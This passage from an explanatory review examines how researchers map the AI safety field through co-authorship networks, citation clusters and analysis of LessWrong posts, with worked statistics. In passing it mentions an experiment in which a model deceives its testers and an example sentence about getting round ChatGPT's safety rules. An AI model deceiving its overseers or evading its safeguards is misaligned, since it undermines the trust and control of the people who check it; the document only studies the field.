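The students also drew a network of institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities had higher eigenvector centrality, which rises when an institution collaborates with other central institutions. A company that publishes many papers mainly with its own staff scores low, so the students concluded that the companies' research is fairly insular.

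Assortativity, apparently by type of institution, was only 0.087. If half of all links would join institutions of the same type by chance, this value would raise the share to 54 per cent. Companies, universities and non-profits therefore worked together almost as often as chance would predict. The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, where different institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent.

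People who had listed more than one affiliation were especially important connectors, making up less than 10 per cent of authors but over 60 per cent of those in the top quarter by betweenness. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career. Part of this pattern may arise because people with several papers in the corpus have more chances both to change employer and to gain co-authors. Comparing people with the same number of papers would show how much the moves themselves matter.

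### Objections to the corpus

The students published their networks on LessWrong before finishing the study and asked readers to point out flaws. The reader who had pointed to the missing fellowship papers estimated that adding them would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students agreed that it would be important to check their results against a larger, less selective corpus, and said they planned to do so. They had considered selecting papers by quantitative criteria, but feared that keywords would give a distorted picture of such a fragmented field. The problems with the labels in Roytburg and Miller's network suggest that this concern was reasonable.

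The same reader had a more specific objection to the finding that universities are central. Fellowship programmes use mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they are studying, so a project that a non-profit programme organised and paid for could appear in the data as a collaboration between universities. The students accepted that this might be a problem and promised to check how common it was. Until they do, it is uncertain how central universities are.

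The commenter josh l objected that the corpus reflects what a few groups regard as the canon, and recommended adding citation links. Thieser, one of the students, replied that every purposive sample reflects opinions and asked which figures or institutions would balance it. The students had preferred co-authorship because citations can be friendly or hostile and so are harder to interpret.

Readers also suggested comparing AI safety with research that makes AI more capable. This would help a great deal, because if that network had the same large component and mixture of institutions, neither feature could be evidence of anything special about AI safety. The students wanted a comparison too, and had also considered using an unrelated technology such as blockchain.

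### How a network can be both connected and divided

Roytburg and Miller found a deep division, while the Columbia students found that nearly everyone was connected, but these results are compatible. In the example with six people, 86 per cent of links stayed within a sector, yet a single paper joined all six into one component. Two researchers are in the same component if any chain of co-authors connects them, even if very few papers link the sectors.

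The studies also grouped researchers differently. Roytburg and Miller's figures imply an assortativity of about 0.66 between safety and ethics researchers, but the 0.087 comes from grouping AI safety researchers by whether they work at a company, university or non-profit. A safety researcher at Anthropic could write papers with many academics but never with an ethics scholar.

Neither study divided safety researchers by their beliefs. The safety side of Roytburg and Miller's network could include both people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to build it without changing the homophily figure.

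### Whether co-authors think alike

Some evidence from other fields suggests that collaborators agree more than strangers do. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) examines published claims about whether particular drugs increase or decrease the activity of particular genes. Two papers on the same drug and gene agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time when they had an author in common, compared with 88.9 per cent when they did not. Authors who share a laboratory and a method may keep getting the same result, whether or not it is right. But these are narrow factual claims, and even papers with no authors in common usually agreed.

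Co-authors agree much less on matters of judgement. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports that people who had written two papers together disagreed 32 per cent of the time about which made the greater scientific contribution, when both gave a definite ranking. Authors and reviewers disagreed about as often, and random answers would differ half of the time. This is only moderate agreement about work they had done together, and they presumably know less about one another's views on human extinction.

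Co-authorship may be a better guide to whom researchers trust. Authors who submit a paper to the PLOS journals can nominate reviewers, and *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) compared these nominations with co-authorship links. When a reviewer had previously written a paper with one of the authors, the reviewer was an author nominee more than half of the time. Reviewers further away in the co-authorship network were less likely to have been nominated, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). Authors may also nominate former co-authors because they expect a kind review, not because they share a view of the subject.

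None of these studies compared collaborators' beliefs about policy. Karimo, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Positions on Divisive Beliefs Explain Interorganizational Collaboration*, did so for climate policy in 11 countries. They asked ministries, businesses, campaign groups and research organisations to name their long-term partners and to rate at least 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then tested whether organisations with similar answers were more likely to be partners, after allowing for influence, shared partners and other features of the network.

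In 10 of the 11 countries, organisations were more likely to work together if they agreed on the ten most divisive statements, but the strength of the effect varied a lot. Going from the pair of organisations that agreed least to the pair that agreed most multiplied the odds of a partnership by about 2.6 in Finland and 15 in Japan. In Taiwan the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

Karimo and colleagues argue that organisations look for allies when they see opposition, so beliefs that nearly everyone accepts matter little for who works with whom. In all 11 countries, the organisations largely agreed that climate change was happening and that humans were an important cause, but they were more divided over matters such as nuclear power. If AI safety is similar, a link between two researchers would be almost no evidence of whether they think AI could be catastrophic, since most of their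 colleagues think so too. It might be slightly better evidence of whether they support a pause.

However, the partnerships in these countries were between organisations trying to influence policy. The relationship between links and beliefs is probably weaker for co-authors of technical papers, though it could be fairly strong for people who write policy proposals together.

Whether organisations work with like-minded partners also seems to depend on political rules. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) analysed 551 organisations in nine countries, using data from the same project. Organisations worked more with like-minded partners in countries where a bare majority can govern than in those where policy needs broad agreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose authors have a mixture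 of outlooks, resembles the countries that need broad agreement.

### Other reasons for working together

Even if linked researchers share beliefs, something else may have caused both the link and the agreement. People often write papers with whoever is nearby, and Newman thought working at the same institution was perhaps the most likely reason for the clusters in the data. An office in Berkeley might bring together people who already think alike, or they might come to agree after years of talking to each other.

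Supervision also creates links. A professor who writes papers with ten doctoral students becomes a hub, and the students may have chosen the professor for a research topic, a reputation or a funded place. Fellowship programmes pair newcomers with mentors for a few months, which can lead to a paper by people who had never met before. Funders can encourage collaboration by paying for joint projects, and a funder that favours a particular theory of AI risk may also select researchers who believe it.

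Missing links are just as ambiguous, because most pairs of researchers in any large field have never worked together, including many who agree. Safety and ethics researchers have another reason not to meet. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that ethics scholars have two dedicated peer-reviewed conferences, while AI safety has none. It also finds that both literatures deal with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Researchers in separate networks can therefore share some concerns.

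A dense network could make agreement less informative. Newman noticed that the shortest path between two experts on networks ran through people outside their field. He considered this healthy, because experts from different "camps" are more likely to form independent opinions than experts who all come from one group. If most AI safety researchers had trained with the same few people, their opinions would be less likely to be independent.

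To find out whether co-authors share beliefs, researchers would have to survey the people in the network. Suppose that co-authors gave the same answer about a pause in AI development 70 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for other pairs. If people at the same employer who had never written a paper together also agreed 70 per cent of the time, the employer would explain the difference just as well as co-authorship. Researchers could test for this by comparing co-authors' agreement with a null model that shuffles answers only among people with the same employer. They could do the same for funders, cities and supervisors if the sample were large enough.

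Repeating the survey would help show whether people choose collaborators who already agree with them or become more alike in their views after working together. But the surveyors would need to match answers to names on papers, which would probably discourage some people from replying.

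## Citation links and maps of the literature

Researchers who have never worked together can still cite the same papers, so citations connect many people whom a co-authorship network does not. Analysts use citations to draw maps on which related papers form clusters. Researchers whose papers are in the same cluster might share beliefs, but only if people tend to accept the work they cite.

### Three ways to link papers

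Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019) define three common links between papers in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if paper *i* cites paper *j*, and 0 otherwise.

- Direct citation links two papers if either cites the other: max(*c*ᵢⱼ, *c*ⱼᵢ).
- Bibliographic coupling counts the references that two papers have in common: Σₖ *c*ᵢₖ*c*ⱼₖ.
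- Co-citation counts the other papers that cite both: Σₖ *c*ₖᵢ*c*ₖⱼ.

Direct citations, shared references and co-citations can group the same papers in completely different ways. In an invented example, paper A (2024) detects deception in language models with a method from paper B (2021), which it cites. Paper C (2024) cites and criticizes the argument in paper D (2021) that advanced AI will seek power. Direct citations therefore pair A with B and C with D. A and C cite the same benchmark, and B and D cite the same textbook, so shared references pair A with C and B with D. In 2026, a review of AI risks cites A and D, and an essay on weak evidence in AI research cites B and C, so co-citations pair A with D and B with C.

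| Method | Pairs | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | A–B, C–D | A uses B's method; C attacks D's argument |
| Bibliographic coupling | A–C, B–D | Shared benchmark; shared textbook |
| Co-citation | A–D, B–C | The 2026 review; the 2026 essay |

All three groupings are accurate, but none shows who agrees with whom. Direct citation even pairs C with the paper that C was written to refute.

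The methods also suit different periods. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, whereas bibliographic coupling works as soon as a paper has a reference list. Waltman and colleagues had no true classification to test the methods against, so they checked whether papers in the same cluster used similar words, and found that coupling did better on this test than direct citation or co-citation. *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (2015) favours direct citation for clusters that span a long history, but notes that coupling had done better on a recent five-year window. Coupling is therefore probably the better choice for a field as young as AI safety.

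Analysts also control how many clusters they get. Waltman and colleagues use a technique that looks for the grouping with the highest total of (relatedness − γ) over all pairs of papers in the same cluster, where the analyst picks γ. Merging two clusters raises the total only if the average relatedness between their members is above γ. If that average is 0.2, the papers form one cluster when γ is 0.1 and two when γ is 0.3. The number of clusters on a map therefore doesn't show how many schools of thought a field has.

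### What a citation means

People cite papers for many reasons. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces a scheme that Chubin and Moitra proposed in 1975 to classify them. In this scheme, a cited paper may be central to the new research, supply a tool for it, or offer independent support. The citing author may also mention the paper without comment, or consider it partly or completely wrong.

Citations that mention a work without comment seem to be the most common kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to classify citations in 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. It classed 21 per cent as supporting, 19 per cent as contrasting and 60 per cent as mere mentions. If two authors cited the same work and their purposes were independent, both would support it about 4 per cent of the time (0.21²), and at least one would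 merely mention it 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4²).

Even a supporting citation may not express agreement. Liu and colleagues count a citation as supporting if the new paper uses a cited method that fits its approach, and a researcher can use Anthropic's training methods without sharing Anthropic's views on risk. A contrasting citation may only name an older technique that the new one outperforms. Outright criticism could be much rarer than 19 per cent. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) mentions a study of an immunology journal that found only 2.4 per cent of citations were negative.

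Citations made purely out of courtesy also seem to be rare. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes a study of 32 French chemists in which only 20 of 1,410 references were purely social. But Liu and colleagues found that authors often cite people close to them in the co-authorship network, especially when they cite in support. Supportive citations may therefore partly duplicate the information in a co-authorship network.

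Citations may become less informative as researchers use language models to write. Liu and colleagues removed citing sentences from papers and had six models write replacements. Only 11 to 17 per cent of the models' citations were contrasting. When the original sentence was contrasting, the replacement was supportive in 12.5 to 31.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All six models are now old, and authors can edit what a model writes, so the effect on published papers may be smaller.

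### An early map of safety research

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET had already grouped publications into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on robustness (making AI reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. Their search had four steps:

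1. They took keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning", from three overviews of AI safety and the papers cited there.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from each cluster and kept 13 clusters that seemed to focus on safety.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each, and dropped clusters in which less than 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant.

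The eight remaining clusters contained 15,197 papers, with about 6,150 in robustness, 5,000 in interpretability and 4,040 in reward learning. Only one paper in twenty had to contain a keyword, so the search could pick up related work that used other terms.

However, the people in these clusters did not necessarily share a concern about advanced AI. Most of the robustness papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The reward-learning clusters were largely about robots, and much of the work seemed aimed at making them more responsive to their users. Toner and Acharya called reward learning an awkward fit for "AI safety". Their estimates of how much of it was relevant are also uncertain, since they give 81 per cent for one cluster in the main text and 56 per cent for the same cluster in an appendix.

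The works most closely related to beliefs about catastrophe were in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers, which failed the second step because fewer than half of its papers were about AI. Its most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Toner and Acharya thought many people probably cited Moravec for the idea that tasks humans find easy are often hard for machines. Someone could cite all four works without believing that AI threatens humanity.

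### Who publishes safety research

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts individual articles instead of clusters. ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems work as intended in actual use, "with minimal adverse side effects". The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment and bias, but usually leaves out research agendas, policy research and arguments about what fairness is. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then chose keyword rules and other simple tests that matched those labels fairly well. They used these tests to label more articles and trained a classifier on the result.

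ETO's *AI safety* has the latest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. It counts an article for every country where one of the article's authors works, and "top-cited" means the most cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of top-cited articles | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
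| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

In ETO's data, Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). The ten companies that published the most include Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both among the top three producers in the Columbia students' hand-picked corpus. ETO's data covers a broad effort to make AI work properly, and people who worry about catastrophe may be a small part of that effort.

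Comparing ETO's editions is not a sound way to find a trend in the American share. *Still a drop in the bucket* put the share at 30 per cent of 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500 American articles. The new edition has only 11,829, although the number should have risen, because the new period starts and ends a year later and American output was growing. The apparent rapid fall in the share is therefore more likely to come from a change in ETO's data or methods than from a real decline.

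### Papers and forum posts on one map

Citation databases seldom include forum posts, but analysts can map posts and papers together by comparing their wording. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) mapped 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site where researchers share ideas quickly. They also collected blogs, books, newsletters, transcripts and wiki pages, plus about 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison, but did not use these to build the map.

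A language model called SPECTER converted each paper's title and abstract, or each post's title and opening paragraphs, into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorted the documents into five clusters, and the team named each cluster after looking at its most prolific authors and most common words. They used another program to reduce the 768 numbers to two coordinates for the map.

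| Cluster | Subject | Documents | Main outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |
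| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and keeping AI from violating them | 670 | Alignment Forum |

(The clusters add up to 3,201 documents, more than the 2,845 in the two collections, for reasons that aren't clear.)

The clusters look more like topics than rival camps. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. Kirchner and colleagues warned that similar texts don't imply similar methods or research agendas, and that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective. Language models were the map's main example of tools, but they now often work as agents, so the map is mainly of historical interest.

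Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. On papers held back for testing, it had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen other paper 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using cited papers for comparison made the test fairly hard. The classifier also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics.

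The team then used it to add 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, over six times as many as they had collected by hand. Some of these may not be about alignment, because even a classifier with a low error rate accepts many unrelated papers when relevant ones are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 AI papers are about alignment, and a classifier accepts 40 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It will accept 80 alignment papers and 490 others.

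### Opponents in the same cluster

More recent maps show that people who disagree can still appear close together. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) applied bibliographic coupling to 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. It gave less weight to references that many documents share, so that a few famous works wouldn't dominate the links. Of the ten relevant clusters, one was about AI. Most documents in that cluster examine the dangers of AI, but some argue that these are overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention. The critics are presumably in this cluster because they cite the arguments they reject.

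Hostile and friendly references would look the same on a citation map. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh addressed this problem by having a language model read 1,780 AI safety papers and 1,775 AI ethics papers. Sixty per cent of the safety papers and 75 per cent of the ethics papers never referred to the other field, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Of the ethics papers that did refer to safety, 5.5 per cent rejected its framing outright and 4.8 per cent tried to connect the two fields' problems.

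The model's judgements are less certain than the percentages suggest. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled a subset themselves, they at first agreed only modestly with the model (a kappa of 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own labels, so the later figures aren't an independent check.

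For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), researchers read 94 influential papers and scored each one's philosophical position by hand. This comes closer to measuring belief than counting citation links does. But they started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback or building helpful assistants, so the sample may underrepresent people who reject that approach.

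### What the databases miss

A map can include only documents that someone has indexed. Three-quarters of the documents in Kirchner and colleagues' two main collections were forum posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers because new safety work often appears outside peer-reviewed venues. None of these maps includes companies' internal papers.

The choice of documents can change what the field seems to be about. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the vocabulary of peer-reviewed safety papers and presents the field as an extension of traditional engineering safety, with an emphasis on stability and meeting constraints. Kirchner and colleagues' map includes forum posts, and its largest cluster is conceptual groundwork for alignment.

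When a database omits documents, it also loses links between the papers it includes. If two papers respond to the same forum post and share no other references, bibliographic coupling will show no connection between them unless the database includes the post. Even in the conference papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 13 per cent of citations had no match in a large commercial database, although some of those may have been badly formatted.

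ETO's figure for China is probably too low because ETO omits articles without an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data difficult to obtain.

Toner and Acharya repeated their search in a Chinese database with translated keywords and found no additional clusters. They suggested that Chinese researchers either published in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the existing clusters. This gives some reassurance about the technical topics they studied, but they called the check informal and did it before the recent growth in Chinese safety research. It could also have missed a small Chinese literature scattered across several clusters.

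### From references to beliefs

Citation maps show which works researchers cite in common and which topics they study separately. Shared references are consistent with an epistemic community, but also with a long-running argument in which everyone cites their opponents.

Researchers could survey authors to find out whether they agree with the works they cite. For example, they could take the main claims of the 20 works that AI safety papers cite most often and ask the citing authors whether they accept each one. Choosing authors from every cluster on a citation map would prevent one busy topic from supplying most of the answers. The survey should also include forum writers and people who publish in Chinese, whom the map may have missed.

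## Analysis of forum discussions

Many arguments about AI safety appear only on web forums, which citation databases rarely cover. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the field, said in an interview for Overthink (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that people post research on forums without peer review and that others build on it very quickly.

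LessWrong, founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been a hub for arguments about AI safety for more than a decade. Some posts run to over 20 pages, and the comments can be almost as detailed, which makes the forum attractive to people who study beliefs. But *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that few large studies have yet looked at how people discuss AI, and hardly any of those are about AI safety researchers.

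### Ways of studying text

The oldest method is close reading. Researchers label passages in a small number of texts, merge the labels into a few categories, and write a codebook with rules for applying the categories. A human reader can recognise a joke, or notice that an author describes a view only to reject it. But close reading is slow, and two readers may label the same post differently.

Topic models can sort thousands of texts without categories chosen in advance. One program, BERTopic, groups texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers like those behind Kirchner and colleagues' map) and lists each group's typical words. The analyst then has to work out what each group is about. In one study of LessWrong, a topic's typical words were "language", "llm", "llms" and "actor", so the researchers expected posts about language models becoming agents. When they read the posts, they found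 that most of the "actors" were people who might misuse a language model.

Classifiers apply categories that researchers have already defined. The simplest ones look for keywords, but a keyword classifier left about 60 per cent of the LessWrong documents unclassified. An embedding classifier instead measures how similar a post is to example sentences, even if they have few words in common. The usual measure for two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

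similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

### Abstract and tangible risk

The LessWrong study combined all three methods to find out how the discussion of AI risk changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers collected 901 posts by 454 authors from the year before and the year after, using the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment". Cleaning the data left 884 posts. They then worked in five steps:

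1. They used BERTopic to sort posts and comments into 108 topics, and chose two in which activity seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.
2. They read 20 highly upvoted posts and comments from these topics, then studied six posts in more depth. This gave them two categories. "Abstract" risk means future catastrophes that AI itself would cause, usually argued philosophically. "Tangible" risk means harm that people could do with current systems, usually argued from evidence about what those systems can do.
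3. They wrote 32 example sentences for each category. One abstract example was "Nanobots could disassemble all matter on Earth to create paperclips", and one tangible example was about getting round ChatGPT's safety rules.
4. They calculated two scores for each post, one per category. A score was 0.7 times the post's similarity to the closest example plus 0.3 times its average similarity to all 32.
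5. They assigned the post to the category with the higher score, and called that score the classifier's "confidence".

If a post has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest abstract example and an average similarity of 0.3 to the abstract examples, its abstract score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the corresponding figures for the tangible examples are 0.5 and 0.4, its tangible score is 0.47. The classifier therefore labels the post abstract with a confidence of 0.51.

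"Confidence" is a misleading name for this number, because it measures how much the post resembles the abstract examples and doesn't take into account its score for the other category. A post with scores of 0.30 and 0.05 would be a much clearer case but would have lower "confidence".

Some research also fits neither category well. An experiment in which a current model deceives its testers is about danger from the AI itself, like research on abstract risk, but uses evidence from an existing system, like research on tangible risk.

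### Checking the classifier against human coders

To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 40 posts and then agreed on a final label for each. The classifier matched the final label for 34 posts, or 85 per cent. With so few posts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. Most of the 884 posts were classed as abstract, so a program that labelled every post "abstract" might have scored between 60 and 70 per cent on a typical sample.

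On average, two coders gave a post the same label 80.1 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of coders, and *P*ₑ is the rate we would expect if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If coders use two labels equally often, *P*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If they use one of the labels 90 per cent of the time, *P*ₑ is 0.82, and 80 per cent agreement is slightly worse than chance.

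The team reported a kappa of 0.615, which means the coders agreed far more than chance but still differed on many posts. (With two labels, 80.1 per cent agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.60, so the two figures may come from slightly different data. The discrepancy is too small to matter.)

The classifier's 85 per cent is not directly comparable with the coders' 80.1 per cent, though the researchers took the higher figure as a good sign. The first figure measures how often the classifier matched a final label, and the second measures how often individual coders agreed with one another. Since pairs of coders agreed about 80 per cent of the time, all three coders must have agreed on about 28 of the 40 posts, with one outvoted on each of the other 12. If the final label usually followed the majority, the average coder matched it about 90 per cent of the time, slightly more often than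 the classifier did.

### The shift after ChatGPT

The share of posts classed as tangible rose from 28.5 per cent in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5 per cent in the year after. The researchers also subtracted each post's abstract score from its tangible score, which avoids forcing mixed posts into one category. Among posts with a confidence of at least 0.35, the average difference moved towards tangible risk by 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers called this a medium-to-large effect, but by the usual convention it falls between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

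They found a smaller shift, of 0.29 standard deviations, around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If they compared all earlier posts with all later ones, a single jump after ChatGPT's release could explain much of this shift, because the earlier posts would include a full year from before ChatGPT existed.

Random classifier errors would make the rise after ChatGPT look smaller, so they can't explain it. If the classifier mislabelled 15 per cent of posts in each category, the true tangible share would have risen from about 19 to 35 per cent.

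A systematic mistake could explain some of this result, however. At least one tangible example mentions ChatGPT, which nobody could have written about before its release. After that, an otherwise abstract post about superintelligence might mention ChatGPT in its first paragraph, which would make it more similar to the tangible examples. The researchers could test this by removing product names from the examples and running the classifier again. They could also check its accuracy separately for each year, though they would need many more than 40 hand-labelled posts.

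Even if the rise is real, it may have come from new writers, attracted by ChatGPT, who were more interested in misuse. Comparing posts by people who wrote in both years would show whether existing members changed what they wrote about.

### Whether the writers formed two camps

The researchers concluded that LessWrong had one shared discussion of AI risk rather than two ideological camps. Their main evidence was that 94 per cent of authors had written in both categories when the researchers included posts with low confidence scores. But this share fell as they raised the confidence threshold, to 2.3 per cent for the posts with the highest scores.

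The fall doesn't show that there were camps, because a higher threshold leaves fewer posts per author, and someone with only one remaining post can't have written in both categories. If all authors were alike, and each of their posts had a one-in-three chance of being tangible, an author with *k* posts would have written in both categories with probability 1 − (2/3)ᵏ − (1/3)ᵏ.

| Posts per author above the threshold | Share of authors with posts in both categories |
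|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 98% |

The share would therefore fall sharply as posts were excluded, even though no author preferred either category.

The 94 per cent figure is also weak evidence that researchers don't form camps. If the classifier got 15 per cent of posts wrong, an author with ten posts, all truly abstract, would have an 80 per cent chance of appearing in both categories (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

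The figure is also too high to be the share of all authors. At most about 350 of the 884 posts were classed as tangible, and an author must have written at least one of these to count in both categories. There were roughly 450 authors, so the share can't have been much above 80 per cent. The figure may be so high because the researchers let one post count in both categories if both of its scores passed the threshold, which could easily happen when the threshold was low.

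A fairer test would include only authors with several posts and compare them with a null model. This model would shuffle the category labels among the posts many times, keeping each author's number of posts the same. If far fewer authors had written in both categories in the real data than in the shuffled data, that would suggest people specialise.

### Changes of topic and changes of belief

Specialising in a topic is different from belonging to a camp. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will take over. In 2022 she writes about takeover, and in 2023 she writes about criminals misusing chatbots because she now has a chatbot to test. The classifier would record a move from abstract to tangible risk, although her estimate is still 20 per cent. If she had instead raised her estimate to 60 per cent and kept writing about takeover, the classifier would have recorded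 no change.

Embeddings also capture a post's subject much better than its position. A post arguing that nanobots will turn the Earth into paperclips and one ridiculing that idea would probably both be classed as abstract. The study is therefore good evidence of what LessWrong users discussed, but it can't show whether they became more or less worried about extinction.

Analysts can get closer to beliefs by extracting the claims people make and the reasons they give. *Why They Disagree* (2025) does this for leading optimists and pessimists who appeared on the Lex Fridman podcast. It reports that their disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions, and less about morals. The speakers included prominent critics of AI safety, so this doesn't show what AI safety researchers disagree about among themselves. The speakers' stated reasons may also differ from the reasoning that led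 to their opinions.

Language models make this kind of extraction easy, and analysts also use them to study public comments to governments. In one Twitter project, a fellow in a programme on AI and human reasoning started with about 50 hand-picked accounts and used data on who followed whom to find more. A language model then used roughly 400,000 tweets to summarise the views of about 740 accounts, and the summaries were sorted into five worldviews. Two resemble the camps Tegmark described. People in the first want to build AGI with strong institutions and technical safeguards, while those in the second want an immediate international moratorium.

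These groups are plausible, but summarising an account in a paragraph can remove the doubts and exceptions that would place someone between two groups. The models also misread some jokes and sarcasm. In a companion analysis of posts on Bluesky and Truth Social, some of the posts that a model cited as evidence for a claim meant the opposite.

### Who writes and what readers see

Even a perfect reading of every post would only describe people who post. LessWrong gets about 1.7 million visits a month, but in two years only 454 people wrote the posts in the study and 1,622 commented on them. One person can make many visits, but most readers clearly stay silent. They may agree and have nothing to add, or they may think the whole discussion is misguided.

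A few prolific authors can also dominate the results. Suppose nine people each write one post about misuse, and a tenth writes eleven posts about takeover. Then 55 per cent of the posts are about takeover, but only 10 per cent of the authors wrote about it. The LessWrong researchers cited their 454 authors as a sign of broad participation, but an average of two posts each could mean that most people wrote one and a few wrote dozens. The researchers should also have reported results with each author counted equally.

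Moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, partly for how well it fits the site's standards. This keeps out careless writing, but may also deter critics who argue in a different style. Readers vote posts up or down, and votes count for more when they come from users who have earned more approval. If 30 new users upvote a post with one point each and five established users downvote it with six points each, its score is zero, even though most voters liked it. The LessWrong team chose its first 20 texts by upvotes, so its categories may partly reflect what established members like to read.

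Many LessWrong users write under pseudonyms, which may let company employees say things they wouldn't say under their own names. But because of the pseudonyms, analysts often can't tell who works on AI safety. In the site's 2023 community survey, only 56.5 per cent of the 558 respondents worked in computing, so many people who write about AI risk there may not be AI safety researchers.

In the same survey, 63.9 per cent of respondents accepted consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its outcomes. If this is typical of the people who post, forum texts could make AI safety researchers look more united in their values than they are.

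### The epistemic culture of AI safety

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues studied forums as part of a wider community. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one epistemic community. They examined four kinds of activity: community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Navaie describes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed how people in the community behave and produce knowledge.

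The project began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that many people in the field had read the same books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's work on effective altruism. They also found close personal ties, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They think these habits help the community gain influence but could also lead to a monoculture, in which everyone thinks alike.

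This is strong evidence of shared practices but weaker evidence of shared beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which correspond to only two of Haas's four criteria. They also assume that the community exists, since they set out to explain how it develops and maintains itself.

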